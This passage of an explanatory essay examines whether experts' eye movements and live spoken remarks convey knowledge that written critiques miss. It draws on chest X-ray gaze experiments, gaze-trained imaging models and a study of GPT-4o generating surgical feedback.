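An eye tracker can record where an expert looks, and a computer can show this to a novice as a moving circle on the same image. Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) tested this with chest X-rays in *Viewing Another Person's Eye Movements Improves Identification of Pulmonary Nodules*. Radiographers had to find nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of lung cancer. Their score is roughly the probability that they were more confident about a real nodule than about a false alarm, so 0.5 is chance.

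In one experiment, 60 radiographers looked at each X-ray for 20 seconds before marking any nodules. One group saw the plain image, and another saw an expert radiologist's eye movements on it. A third group saw eye movements that someone had made while looking at abstract patterns, but the researchers told them these were an expert's. First-year students scored 0.66 with the plain image, 0.66 with the unrelated eye movements and 0.79 with the expert's. Experienced radiographers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 in all three conditions, with no significant difference.

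The last experiment, with 40 first-year students, compared four sets of eye movements. The researchers told all the students that they were following an expert.

| Eye movements shown | Share of viewing time spent on nodules | Students' score |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained person with no task | 3.8% | 0.62 |
| An untrained person searching for nodules | 27.8% | 0.72 |
| The expert's, from a different X-ray | 6.1% | 0.61 |
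| The expert's, from the same X-ray | 27.7% | 0.75 |

The untrained searcher helped the students almost as much as the expert did. This person scored only 0.51 on the task, despite looking at nodules for as long as the expert did, so much of the benefit can come from someone who knows very little. Expertise may still matter, because with only ten students in each group, the expert's true advantage could be as large as 0.10.

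Looking at a nodule and recognising it are evidently different skills. Litchfield and colleagues cite earlier research in which readers had looked at around 70% of the nodules they missed. The eye movements probably gave the students a short list of places to check, which they judged using their own training.

The students saw the eye movements on the same X-rays they then assessed, so the experiments don't show that they would do better on new X-rays without help. No group received the locations in words, such as "check behind the left collarbone".

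Surgeons might benefit less from seeing an expert's eye movements, since a trainee who finds the right place still has to make the right movement. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, however, describes an experiment in which real-time audio and visual feedback improved surgical dissection among weaker performers. The experiment combined the two kinds of feedback, so it did not measure how much the visual part contributed.

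### Training models on gaze and live feedback

Some chest X-ray collections include recordings of radiologists' eye movements and of what they said as they looked. In *Seeing Like Radiologists*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use these recordings to train CoGaze, a model that learns to link parts of an image to words. Suppose a radiologist spends 60% of her viewing time on one patch of the image, 30% on the next and 10% on a third while she describes a shadow. CoGaze estimates how well her words match each patch, and training penalises it when its estimates differ from those shares. The eye movements are needed only during training, so the finished model can work on X-rays that come without them.

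CoGaze did better than earlier models on several tasks, by up to 23.2% when recognising diseases without training for that specific task. But it also uses the patient's history and disease labels, and only a minority of the X-rays came with eye-movement data, so these gains don't measure what the eye movements added.

*Eyes on the Image* (Riju, 2025) reports that training a classifier to follow radiologists' eye movements raised its F1 score for diagnosis by 13.3% and its AUC, another accuracy measure, by 4.4%. The classifier also used transcripts of the radiologists' speech, so this is probably the closest available estimate of what gaze adds to words. However, the eye movements were also part of the classifier's input, so some of the gain may come from its being shown where a radiologist had looked on the same image it was classifying, as Litchfield's students were.

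Live surgical teaching has also become training data. *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used 4,210 remarks that trainers made during 33 operations. GPT-4o extracted any instrument, action or tissue the trainer mentioned, and a second model learned to predict these from ten seconds of video. GPT-4o then wrote its own feedback from the video and the predictions. This feedback scored 2.44 on average, compared with 2.17 when GPT-4o had only the video, on a scale from 1 (unsafe or the opposite of what the trainer said) to 5 (a perfect match). The share of acceptable feedback rose from 21% to 42%.

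That comparison is with video alone. Nobody wrote critiques of the same operations to train a second model, so it is unclear whether live remarks are better training data than written ones. The live remarks would probably be poor training data without the video, because by the paper's counts fewer than half of them named any instrument, action or tissue. A trainee told to "buzz it", for example, should use the electric current that seals blood vessels, but only someone watching at that moment knows what "it" is.

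*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) treats the trainee's response and the trainer's reaction as signs that feedback worked. A developer could use the same signs to choose training remarks. That choice would favour remarks that got a quick result over explanations that help months later.

### Unspoken, or only unwritten

If pointing teaches a novice something that written feedback did not, the expert must have been able to locate it, even if she didn't describe it. The experiments make it plausible that experts can locate some of what their critiques leave out, but they haven't compared pointing with a careful written description. What pointing conveys may not all be tacit in the strict sense, since a radiologist could describe the position of a shadow in words, although pointing is quicker.

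Robotic surgery shows that, when they have to, experts can put into words some of what they normally teach by touch. According to *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, the trainer and trainee can't gesture to each other as usual or handle the tissue together, so trainers describe what they would otherwise show. The review doesn't establish whether trainees learn as much from the descriptions as from touch.

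The physician who feels that letter A gives a wrong impression of the patient could highlight the sentences that seem to cause it, even if she can't explain why. If several physicians independently marked the same sentences, researchers could rewrite those sentences and see whether new readers still got the wrong impression. If the marks were scattered, the impression might come from the letter as a whole, or the physicians might be guessing.

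Highlighting would work less well for omissions, such as the missing apixaban dose. In the study by Wagner-Menghin and colleagues, supervisors chose scenes from a video of a doctor interviewing a patient and explained in writing what had gone well or badly. The supervisors who mentioned missing information were mainly doctors. A company that replaced written critiques with highlights or eye tracking could lose the criticisms that need a doctor's knowledge.
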